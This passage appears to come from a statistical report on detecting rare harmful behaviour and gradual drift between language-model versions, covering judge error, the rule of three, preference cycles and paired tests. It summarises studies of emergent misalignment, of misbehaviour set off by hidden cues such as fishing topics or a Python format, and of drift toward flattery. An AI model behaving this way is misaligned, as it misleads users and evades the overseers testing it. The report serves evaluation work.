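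### A scorer that makes mistakes

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for how an LLM judge's errors change the rate it reports. If the behavior's real frequency is $f$, the judge catches a share $s$ of real cases and it wrongly flags a share $a$ of the others, then the share of answers it flags is

$$p_{\text{flag}} = s f + a(1-f).$$

If a behavior rises from 0.1% of answers to 1%, a judge that catches every case but has a 1% false-alarm rate will flag 1.1% of the old version's answers and 2.0% of the new version's. The tenfold rise then appears as less than a doubling, and detecting it takes about 4,000 answers per version.

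A false-alarm rate of about 1% is realistic. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports 3 false positives in 200 checked cases with Opus and 1 in 200 with GPT-5.5. The study could ignore these errors because the behavior it measured occurred in about 11% of cases. If the behavior occurred in only 0.1% of cases, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce ten false alarms for every real case. In *SITO* (2026), a commercial text-safety service wrongly flagged 1.3% of harmless English texts and caught 88.6% of harmful ones. With those error rates, the developer would need about 5,900 answers per version.

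Many individual flags would also be wrong. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), which concerns predictions of violent crime, shows that when 1% of cases are real, half of a tool's flags are correct only if it is 99 times as likely to flag a real case as any other case. In the example, half of the judge's flags are correct for the new version, but only about 9% are correct for the old version.

People can correct this by rereading the flagged answers. With 1,400 answers from each version, the judge would flag about 43 in total, few enough to check by hand. If the judge misses nothing and the people make no mistakes, 1,400 answers per version are again enough.

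The developer could instead correct the rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which solves the equation above for the real frequency:

$$f = \frac{p_{\text{flag}} - a}{s-a}.$$

This correction recovers frequencies of 0.1% and 1% from the flagged shares, but it doesn't remove the noise from false alarms, so the test still needs about 4,000 answers per version. It can also give wrong results if the judge's error rates differ between versions. If a change in style raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.9%, the share of flagged answers would rise from 1.1% to 2.0% with no increase in harm.

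Scorers' error rates differ depending on which model wrote the text. The service tested in *SITO* had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on cases written by Claude and 2.3% on cases written by Gemini. The difference between two versions of one model is probably smaller, but a difference of less than one percentage point is enough to matter here. When Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, a correction that assumed the same error rates for both could produce a high-confidence result in favor of the wrong model. The developer should therefore check a sample of harmless answers from each version.

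### When a test finds nothing

A developer may find no harmful answers at all. If the true frequency is $f$, the chance of finding none in $n$ independent answers is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $f$ gives

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three: after $n$ answers without a case, the upper 95% limit on the frequency is about $3/n$.

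Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, crediting it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and a coauthor. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, the results were compatible with a risk as high as 0.4% or 12%.

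If a language model gives 300 answers without a case of the behavior, the upper limit on the behavior's rate is 1%. With 3,000 such answers, the limit is 0.1%. The limit is the highest rate reasonably compatible with the test results, so a smaller test gives a higher limit even if the model is equally safe.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a clean result puts an upper limit of 0.57% on the harm rate. A model with a harm rate of 1% would get a clean result only 0.5% of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against that rate. It is weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%, because a model with that rate would get a clean result 59% of the time. A clean result favors a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by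 only 1.3 to 1.

Two clean results also don't show that the versions are equally safe. If the old version's rate of harmful answers were 0.03% and the new version's 0.3%, there would still be about an 18% chance that neither gave a harmful answer to any of the 520 prompts.

These calculations treat the answers as independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and some tests sample several answers per prompt. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2. The company sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one answer worse than a standard refusal. The 95% confidence interval for that rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. Readers can't calculate the rate per answer because the report doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. About half of the answers to one of the four prompts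 were harmful.

### Choosing prompts

A developer who suspects a particular behavior can test prompts that are likely to produce it. If choosing prompts this way raises the behavior's rate from 1% to 10%, the comparison test needs 1,300 pairs instead of 130,000, and counting needs 130 answers per version instead of 1,400.

The result then applies only to the chosen prompts. Suppose the behavior occurs on 10% of them and never on other prompts. Its overall rate is 1% if the chosen prompts make up a tenth of ordinary use, but 0.01% if they make up a thousandth. To estimate the overall rate, the developer must know how common such prompts are and test a sample of other prompts.

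Without that information, a clean result on chosen prompts does not limit how high the rate could be in ordinary use. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user prompts. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real ones. The benchmark prompts might still resemble real attacks, but the comparison did not measure that.

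A skilled search for failures can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In an illustration by Kaur, testers would find a harmful answer in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If they find nothing, the odds that the model is safe increase by a factor of nine. Matching this with a fixed list would take about 4,400 harmless answers if an unsafe model answered harmfully 0.1% of the time and a safe one 0.05%. But if the testers also found a harmful answer in 85% of safe models, finding nothing would increase the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A developer can estimate the testers' success rate on unsafe models by giving them a model known to be unsafe, but needs models known to be acceptable to estimate their success rate on safe ones.

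### Rates of emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o became malicious on unrelated questions after they trained it on insecure code, an effect called emergent misalignment. The 20% rate reported earlier came from eight questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original researchers selected these questions afterwards because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

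Other researchers have since measured the effect with different training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it with insecure code and with incorrect advice, and found slightly more misalignment from subtly wrong advice than from obviously wrong advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used models fine-tuned on medical, finance or sports data. *Position* (2026) used two sets of harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological.

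*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful measurement for a developer because it is based on ordinary prompts. The researchers gave real users' chatbot requests to a small Qwen model and to a version of it fine-tuned on risky financial advice. An LLM judge found a difference in harmful advice in 3.4% of the pairs of responses, and in each of these the fine-tuned model had given the worse advice.

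| Training data | Test prompts | Misaligned answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 8 selected questions | 20% | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Insecure code | 48 questions fixed in advance | 6% | Schreiber and Goldstein |
| Medical, finance, sports | 168 prompts on other subjects | 27%, 35%, 27% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Aesthetic, scatological preferences | The 8 selected questions | 5.9%, 4.5% | *Position* |
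| Risky financial advice | 500 ordinary requests | 3.4% of pairs | Kempf and colleagues |

If raters rejected the fine-tuned model's harmful advice in the 3.4% of pairs where it appeared and chose evenly in the rest, the original model would win 51.7% of comparisons, and detecting this would take about 9,100 comparisons. In practice, the votes would probably depend mainly on answer length, because the fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68 tokens and the original's averaged 496.

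The rates in the table are not strictly comparable, because the models, judges and scoring rules differ. The effect is also far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, using two random seeds for each. Only two models became more misaligned than copies trained on secure code with both seeds. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. Differences in the length of the training answers largely explained why a few good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost at once.

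Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can differ substantially in which behaviors have become more common. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, where they measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets.

### Triggers nobody thought to test

Some changes appear only when a prompt contains a particular cue. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which contained both fish and a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned.

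If one ordinary prompt in a thousand concerned fishing or the sea, and the model misbehaved on 8.7% of those, a developer would have to read answers to about 34,000 ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If the test prompts never mentioned fishing or the sea, the developer would not see the problem however many answers they read.

The cue can also be a format. In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When they added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. Further training on good examples reduced the problem without removing it. After GPT-4o had trained on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, almost none of its answers to the standard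 questions were misaligned, but the rate was 0.41% with the Python instruction.

The cues in these experiments resembled the training data, so a developer can look for similar problems by writing test prompts that copy the subjects and formats of the new data. This won't help if the developer doesn't know what the harmful examples look like, for instance because someone planted them. A learned assumption may also never appear in ordinary answers. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model fine-tuned to assume that its user was female. Neither of their two methods for finding differences detected the assumption, and a later analysis showed that the model never expressed it in answering their prompts.

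### Forecasting from a small sample

A harmless answer doesn't show how likely the model was to give a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer will show the behavior being studied. It does this either by sampling many answers to the prompt or by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

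The researchers then fit a trend to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend it to a larger number of prompts. For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of $10^{-5}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of $10^{-3}$. The tenfold increase in prompts has multiplied the exponent by 0.6, from −5 to −3. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase will do the same. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of $10^{-1.8}$, or 1.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 a probability of about 8%.

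Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Forecasts of how many prompts would exceed a given probability were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven.

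A forecast that is off by a factor of ten can still warn a developer about a danger that a small test did not reveal, but it may not be accurate enough to compare versions, because the error is as large as a rise from 0.1% to 1%. The method also assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as prompts in ordinary use. If a trigger is missing from the test, its effect will probably be missing from the forecast. An optimization program that searches for the worst possible prompt can also err, either by finding a prompt that no user would ever write or by missing one that many would.

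Researchers can also compare versions directly using token probabilities. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* measured whether fine-tuning had made a fixed misaligned answer more likely relative to an aligned one. For each of the three models, it had done so in nine of the ten answer pairs in a validation set. This method requires no sampling or raters, but someone must first write or find the misaligned answer.

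## What do cycles and gradual drift do to version comparisons?

Developers usually compare a new version with the one it replaces. If version B beats A and C beats B, C may still not beat A, because preferences sometimes run in a cycle. Drift is probably the more common problem. Each release differs too little from the last for a test to detect, but the differences add up over several releases.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

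A person's preferences are transitive if preferring A to B and B to C always goes with preferring A to C. Raters' choices vary, so statisticians restate the rule in terms of win rates. Let $p_{AB}$ be the probability that A beats B. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, describes the weak form as one of the least restrictive:

$$p_{AB} \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \ \text{ and } \ p_{BC} \geq \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p_{AC} \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

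Strong stochastic transitivity starts from the same two conditions but requires $p_{AC} \geq \max(p_{AB}, p_{BC})$. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time, the weak form requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time, while the strong form requires at least 60%.

Thurstone's model with equal, independent noise implies both weak and strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then in this model A's mean impression is at least as high as B's, and B's is at least as high as C's. The gap between A and C is the sum of those two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. A larger gap always means a higher win rate, so A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C. The Bradley–Terry model implies both forms for the same reason.

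If the noise is unequal, only the weak form is guaranteed. Suppose A's mean is one standard deviation above B's, C's mean is 0.1 standard deviations below B's, and C's impressions vary three times as much as A's or B's. A then beats B 76% of the time but beats C only 64% of the time, although C is the worst of the three on average.

Shared noise can also violate the strong form of transitivity. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of one model were more one-sided, as if the Bradley–Terry score gap were 37% wider. A version can therefore beat its close relative more often than it beats another company's model that is slightly worse than that relative.

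### Three sources of cycles

The simplest source of cycles is chance. If three versions are equally good, either version in a pairing is equally likely to win the majority. Two of the eight possible outcomes across the three pairings are cycles, so a cycle appears 25% of the time. Small real differences lower this rate only modestly in a small test. If A beats B and B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 54% of the time, a test with about 100 comparisons per pair will produce a cycle roughly 18% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons per pair, the rate falls to 1.5%.

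Order bias can produce cycles that more data won't remove. Suppose the versions are identical and the first slot gets a bonus of 1.5, as in the earlier example. If the developer always shows A before B, B before C and C before A, each version wins 86% of its comparisons in the first slot, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a cycle. Showing each pair equally often in both orders prevents this.

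The third source is a rater who weighs several qualities differently from pair to pair. For example, A might be slightly more accurate than B, and B slightly more accurate than C, while C is the warmest and A the least warm. A rater who doesn't notice small differences in accuracy will choose B over A and C over B, because each is warmer. But the difference in accuracy between A and C is large enough to notice, so the rater chooses A over C. These choices form a real cycle in one person's preferences, even though each release looked like an improvement on the last.

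### A majority can cycle when nobody does

Groups can cycle even if every member is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Take three raters with these rankings:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each version loses to another by two votes to one. A single rater's totals across prompts can also cycle if A is best at one kind of request, B at another and C at a third.

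There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". Averaged over any mixture of consistent rankings, the win rates must therefore satisfy

$$p_{AB} + p_{BC} + p_{CA} \leq 2.$$

Three win rates of 67% just reach this limit. Disagreement among consistent raters couldn't explain a cycle with 75% at every step, and order bias would be a good first explanation to check. A cycle with 53% at every step is well within the limit, so the limit doesn't help identify its cause.

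### The dispute over human cycles

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people have cyclical preferences. He used five gambles in which the prize grew as the chance of winning shrank. A later version with updated prizes ranged from an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40 to a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00, in steps of 1 in 24 and $1.40. He expected people to overlook one step in the odds and take the larger prize, but to choose the better odds when the gambles were several steps apart. Tversky selected eight participants from 18 volunteers for signs of this pattern and had them choose between each pair 20 times.

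Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that the evidence for cyclic preferences was much weaker than its reputation. One conceptual objection was that a person whose preferences change over time resembles a group, so the person's majority choices can cycle even if their preferences are consistent at every moment. The researchers' example is a professor who always picks the nearest place to meet but teaches in a different building each day.

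Regenwetter and colleagues also objected on statistical grounds. They tested whether each participant's choices exceeded the limit for mixtures of consistent rankings. Six of Tversky's eight participants exceeded it in the raw proportions, but only one did so significantly. They then reran the experiment with three sets of gambles and 18 people they had not preselected. Of the 54 resulting sets of choices, two exceeded the limit significantly, both from the same person, and a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three.

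Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, objected that someone who is never consistent can pass this test. Suppose a person compares A, B and C in 100 rounds, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 rounds and the reverse in the other 34. Every round is a cycle, but the three win rates are each 66%, which adds up to 1.98 and satisfies the limit. These rates are almost identical to those of a person who switches between three consistent rankings. To distinguish the two, researchers have to look at which choices each person made in the same round.

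The test also assumes that repeated choices are independent. Birnbaum found that 15 of the 18 people in the new experiment chose more similarly in rounds close together in time than in rounds far apart, so their preferences probably shifted during the session.

Despite these objections, Birnbaum agreed that there was very little evidence for the kind of cycles Tversky had claimed. In an earlier study, Birnbaum and a colleague estimated that about 1% of the 327 participants were truly intransitive on one set of three gambles. One person in the 2011 experiment did seem to fit Tversky's description. This person chose the larger prize 80% to 90% of the time in each of three comparisons between neighboring gambles, but only 20% of the time when comparing the first gamble with the last. With so many combinations of gambles to check, that could be a coincidence. Birnbaum suspects that such cases,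 if they are real, occur because people treat two nearly equal chances as the same when they look the same on the page.

The gambles in these experiments differ in two numbers. Chatbot answers differ in many more ways, so raters have more chances to change what they focus on, but none of this evidence shows how often they do.

### Cycles in LLM judges' verdicts

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of cycles in LLM judges, used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare answers from sets of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate when all three models were close in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21% to 23%, however close the models were. The study is now mainly of historical interest because both judges date from 2023.

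Most of these cases involved ties rather than cycles. The researchers treated a pair as tied if the judge's average preference was between 47.5% and 52.5%, and they counted a violation if A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C. Without the tie band, violation rates fell to 0.25–2.9% for the stronger judge and 0.25–2.0% for the weaker one.

Order bias was a large cause of the cycles. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the three closest models, it produced 23 cycles, 22 of them on instructions where swapping the order of the answers had changed at least one of its choices. Asking it to reason in writing first made it less sensitive to order but raised the number of cycles to 47. Allowing ties as well raised the number of violations to 92.

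These inconsistencies mostly disappeared in the overall win rates. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found no cycle among 20 models when they compared them over the whole set of instructions and averaged the results from both orders. When they instead used a single call per comparison, with the order chosen at random, a cycle appeared among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus.

Newer judges also produce few cycles when researchers remove order effects first. In the comparison of news summaries described earlier, Zarei and colleagues kept a set of three summaries only if the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. At most 1.7% of the kept sets contained a cycle, and four of the eight combinations of judge and layout had none. But only 117 to 365 of 800 sets were kept. A true rate of about 2.5% could still produce no cycles in 117 sets, and the filter probably removed the close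 comparisons in which cycles are most likely.

Other recent rates are higher. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycles in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 when judging long answers to questions. A judge choosing at random would produce cycles in 25% of cases. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges had cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of sets of three, but these were concentrated in certain documents. Between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle, and in the worst document, nearly a third of one judge's sets were cyclical. A developer could use cycles to find the prompts where a judge's verdicts are least trustworthy.

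### Does one scale fit chatbot votes?

Votes can violate Thurstone's model without forming a cycle, so some researchers test the fit of the whole model. In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) randomly split the votes in a public dataset in half many times. Each time, they estimated each chatbot's score from one half and checked the predicted win rates against the other. For small groups of the most frequently compared chatbots, up to about nine, the misfit exceeded the 5% threshold in about 10% of splits. With 21 chatbots, it exceeded the threshold in about 60% of splits, for both Thurstone's model and Bradley–Terry.

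Part of this misfit may come from answer order, because the analysis kept track of which answer came first, while the statistical models being tested predict the same win rate in both orders. With fewer chatbots, there are also fewer ways for the data to depart from a model's predictions, so a good fit for nine chatbots is weak evidence that their qualities lie on a single scale.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using 15,001 decided Arena votes on 32 models. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, a misfit this large would occur by chance about 0.7% of the time. The extra one-sidedness that Bakshi and colleagues measured between related models could explain some of the misfit, so this result doesn't imply that voters' preferences are cyclic.

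A single scale also fails to describe language models' own choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations of strong transitivity in every combination of model and dataset it tested, including those with moral dilemmas. The violations were larger than any single ranking with equal, independent noise could produce.

A developer comparing three versions mostly needs to know whether their order is consistent, and the absence of a significant cycle doesn't prove that it is. Toyoda therefore reverses the usual test, much as an equivalence test does, and makes inconsistency the hypothesis to reject. In a cycle, the win rates of A over B, B over C and C over A all lie on the same side of 50%. The test measures the evidence against each of the two directions and keeps the smaller figure. Every win rate $x$ that contradicts a direction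 contributes

$$2n\,[\,x\ln(2x) + (1-x)\ln(2-2x)\,],$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons per pair, and the total must exceed 4.23 for a 5% risk of error. Suppose C beats B 56% of the time, B beats A 56% and C beats A 61%. With 100 comparisons per pair, the smaller figure is 2.9, so the consistent order is not established. With 200, it is 5.8, and the developer can conclude that the order is consistent.

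### Small steps add up

Indifference isn't transitive, even for a perfectly consistent person. If each cup of coffee in a long row has one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighboring cups, but the first and last taste different. The transitivity violations that disappeared with the tie band in the 2025 study were of this kind.

The same thing can happen with model versions. Suppose a developer releases eight updates, and each makes the model more flattering by a d′ of 0.2. At the pace of GPT-4o's personality updates, five in a year, this would take about 19 months. Raters asked which answer is more flattering would pick each new version over its predecessor 56% of the time. But the eight shifts add up to a d′ of 1.6, so raters would pick the last version over the original 87% of the time.

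| Updates between versions | d′ | Newer version called more flattering | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 56% | 830 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 61% | 210 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 71% | 57 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 87% | 20 |

If the developer runs 200 comparisons for each update, each test has about a 36% chance of detecting the change. Several of the eight tests would probably give a significant result, but a developer looking at one release at a time could dismiss each change as slight. Twenty comparisons between the first and last versions would almost certainly detect the accumulated change.

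Equivalence tests don't prevent gradual drift, because they limit the change in each release but not the total. If the limit is 5 points from 50%, a release with a true win rate of 54% over the previous version is within it, and a large enough test will correctly confirm that. After eight such releases in the same direction, the win rate over the original is 79%.

Less frequent behaviors drift in the same way. If blatant flattery rises by 2 percentage points per release, from 4% of answers to 20% over eight releases, raters pick each new version as more flattering than the previous one only 51% of the time, and detecting one step takes about 26,000 comparisons. Raters comparing the first and last versions pick the last as more flattering 58% of the time, and detecting that difference takes about 410 comparisons.

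Shifts accumulate this fast only if they all go in the same direction. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower flattery by 0.2, the typical distance after eight updates would be about 0.57, which gives a win rate of 66%. But a developer who trains every version on similar user feedback rewards the same things each time, which is some reason to expect the shifts to go in the same direction.

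### Keeping an old version in the comparison

A developer can catch drift by comparing each new version with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor. The developer should first have studied the fixed version's behavior and found it acceptable, because the comparison measures only how much the new version differs from it.

Testing the first version directly against the last measures the total change more precisely than adding up the results of earlier comparisons. With 500 comparisons at each of the eight steps, the errors in the estimates accumulate, and the total d′ has a standard error of about 0.22. A direct test has a standard error of about 0.10 with 500 comparisons, an eighth as many.

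The sum can also be systematically wrong, because neighboring versions share much of their noise. If the correlation is 0.5 between neighbors and zero between the first and last versions, each step has a win rate of 58%, compared with 56% if neighbors were uncorrelated too. Adding up eight such steps with Thurstone's simple formula predicts that the last version will beat the first 95% of the time, but the true rate is 87%. And if the developer changed raters or judges between steps, the steps aren't in the same units.

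Raters comparing a newer model against the fixed version should judge the specific quality the developer is worried about, such as flattery. If they only say which answer is better, the newer model's greater capability could hide an increase in flattery.

An old reference becomes less useful for measuring the latest step. If the new version is already at a d′ of 3 from the reference, a further shift of 0.2 raises the win rate only from 98.3% to 98.8%. The same shift raises it by 5.6 points when the two versions start out equal. The choice of reference can also change which of several close candidates looks best. When Xu, Ruis and colleagues ranked 20 models by their win rates against a baseline, using each model in turn as the baseline, only four kept the same place in every ranking. Developers choosing between two candidates should compare them directly and use the reference to measure how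 far each has moved.

Keeping a reference means keeping the old model's weights and settings so that it can answer new prompts. Saved answers to an old set of prompts are easier to keep, but they can't reveal drift on subjects those prompts don't cover, and the comparison becomes misleading if later training data includes the prompts.

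## Which changes do other tests detect better?

When answers can be marked right or wrong, marking both versions' answers to the same questions detects a small loss of accuracy with far less data than asking raters which answer is better. To detect a loss of 0.3 percentage points, a developer might need about 29,000 marked questions but 690,000 side-by-side comparisons. Other methods work without an answer key, but they show less about whether a change matters.

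| Method | What it needs | What it detects well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking the same questions | Answers that can be marked | A net gain or loss in a known behavior | Gains and losses that cancel |
| Marking each question several times | Several marked answers per question | Changes on particular questions | Behaviors the questions don't cover |
| Comparing sets of answers | Several answers per prompt, unmarked | Many kinds of change in wording | Whether the change matters |
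| Comparing behavior scores | A scorer for the behavior | A shift in that behavior, including its spread | Changes with a rare trigger |
| Describing the differences | Many paired answers and models to read them | Changes nobody predicted | Changes that never show in the answers |

### Counting the answers that flip

McNemar's test (1947) compares two sets of right-or-wrong results on the same questions. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used it in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* to check whether methods that make models cheaper to run also make them less accurate. In one case, they compared Llama-3.3 70B with a version that stored some of its intermediate results as 8-bit numbers, using the same 20,282 questions for both.

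| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 11,139 | 453 |
| **Old version wrong** | 395 | 8,295 |

The test ignores the 19,434 questions on which the versions were both right or both wrong. The other 848 flipped. If the new version is no less accurate overall, a flip should be at least as likely to be a gain as a loss. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, McNemar's statistic is

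$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(453-395)^2}{848} \approx 3.97,$$

just above the 3.84 needed for a two-sided false-alarm risk of 5%. Kübler and colleagues tested only for losses and used the binomial distribution, as in the 20-trial flattery test. In 848 coin tosses, 453 or more heads come up about 2.5% of the time.

Matching the two versions' answers question by question makes the test much more sensitive. The loss in accuracy was 0.29 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.14. If the analysis had treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error would have been 0.49 points and the loss would have looked like noise.

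The number of questions needed depends on the share that flip, $f$, as well as on the loss in accuracy, $\delta$. For a one-sided false-alarm risk of 5% and a power of 80%,

$$n \approx \frac{6.2\,f}{\delta^2}.$$

If 4.2% of questions flip between right and wrong, detecting a 0.3-point loss in accuracy takes about 29,000 questions. A preference test would need about 24 times as many comparisons ($1/f$, where $f$ is the fraction of questions that flip) if raters always preferred a right answer to a wrong one and otherwise chose at random. As with rare behaviors, the random votes on unchanged answers add noise that counting correct answers avoids.

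The evidence for the 0.3-point loss is weaker than it may sound. Kübler and colleagues ran three tests on each model and called it worse if any of them gave a p-value below 5%, which could raise the false-alarm risk to as much as 15%. For this model, the p-values were 2.5%, 4.6% and 7.6%. The evidence is much stronger for a smaller model, Llama-3.1 8B, which lost 0.79 points after the same change. It had 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains, and chance would produce an excess of losses at least this large about twice in 100,000 tries.

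One of the three tests measures the largest drop on any single benchmark, so it can detect a loss that the pooled test misses. A copy of the 8B model with 8-bit weights lost only 0.11 points overall, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 21%. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 17 answers became wrong and 4 became right, and the test for the largest drop gave a p-value of 1.4%.

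These models were compressed rather than fine-tuned, but McNemar's test works for any change and any yes-or-no score. Suppose a developer sends 500 harmful requests to both versions. The new version complies with 12 requests that the old one refused, and refuses 2 that the old one answered. If each of these 14 changes were equally likely to go either way, 12 or more would be toward compliance only 0.6% of the time, so the new version probably refuses harmful requests less often.

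### Which questions are worth asking?

Since only flips affect the result, Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They had the original 8B model answer MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, ten times with a little randomness. Nearly half of the questions came out the same way every time. The remaining questions, little more than half of the benchmark, included 89% of the flips in one compressed version and 86% in another.

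This shortcut could be dangerous for safety tests. A well-trained model refuses most harmful requests every time, so the procedure would discard the requests that would reveal a serious loss of refusals. The remaining questions also can't be used to estimate overall accuracy.

Many gaps between models in published rankings are too small to detect with the number of questions used. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated how many questions would be needed to detect each gap with 80% power and a two-sided false-alarm risk of 5%. There were too few questions for 11 of 40 comparisons on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and for 4 of 9 comparisons between neighbors in the top ten on MMLU-Pro. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, every gap of 2 points or less had too few questions, and every gap above 5 points had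 enough.

When a benchmark has too few questions to meet Kotawala's criterion, the models may still differ, and the gap may even be statistically significant. The criterion amounts to requiring a gap of 2.8 standard errors, whereas an ordinary significance test requires 1.96. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. That was only about half the questions needed to meet the criterion, but the p-value was 4.9% by one version of McNemar's test and 5.4% by another.

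The number of questions needed also depends on how similar the models' mistakes are. The top two models on MMLU-Pro differed by 1.2 points and mostly got the same questions wrong, so about 1,700 questions would be enough to detect the gap. The fifth and sixth differed by 1.9 points, but their mistakes overlapped much less, so detecting that gap would take about 5,800. Two versions of one model usually make many of the same mistakes, which is a reason to expect this kind of test to work well for them.

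However, questions about the same subject are not fully independent. When Kotawala allowed for this, the number of MMLU-Pro comparisons with too few questions rose from 4 to 6. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, and detecting that gap would take 432 questions if they were independent. But most of the gap came from a few subjects, and with the adjustment it would take 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. The adjustment matters if a developer wants to draw conclusions about subjects the benchmark doesn't cover.

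### Gains that hide losses

McNemar's test detects only a net change. When Kübler and colleagues tested another 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B, 1,095 answers became wrong and 1,106 became right, so accuracy hardly moved. Yet 8.7% of the answers had flipped, far more than the 1.3% that flipped when the researchers ran the original model again.

A developer needs several answers to each question to find out which questions a new version answers more or less accurately. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, collected ten answers to each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions from two versions of a small Llama model. Accuracy rose from 37.0% with Llama 3 to 38.6% with Llama 3.1. Cacioli applied the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. The index divides the change in a score by the change that measurement noise would typically produce, and a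 result above 1.96 or below -1.96 counts as reliable.

About half of the questions showed no difference because both versions got them right every time or both got them wrong every time. Of the remaining 952, Llama 3.1 did better on 34% and worse on 28%. These changes mostly canceled out, leaving a gain of 1.6 points. Llama 3.1 did better in economics, law and psychology, but in physics it got worse on about three questions for every two on which it improved, so a user who upgraded for help with physics could have ended up with a worse model.

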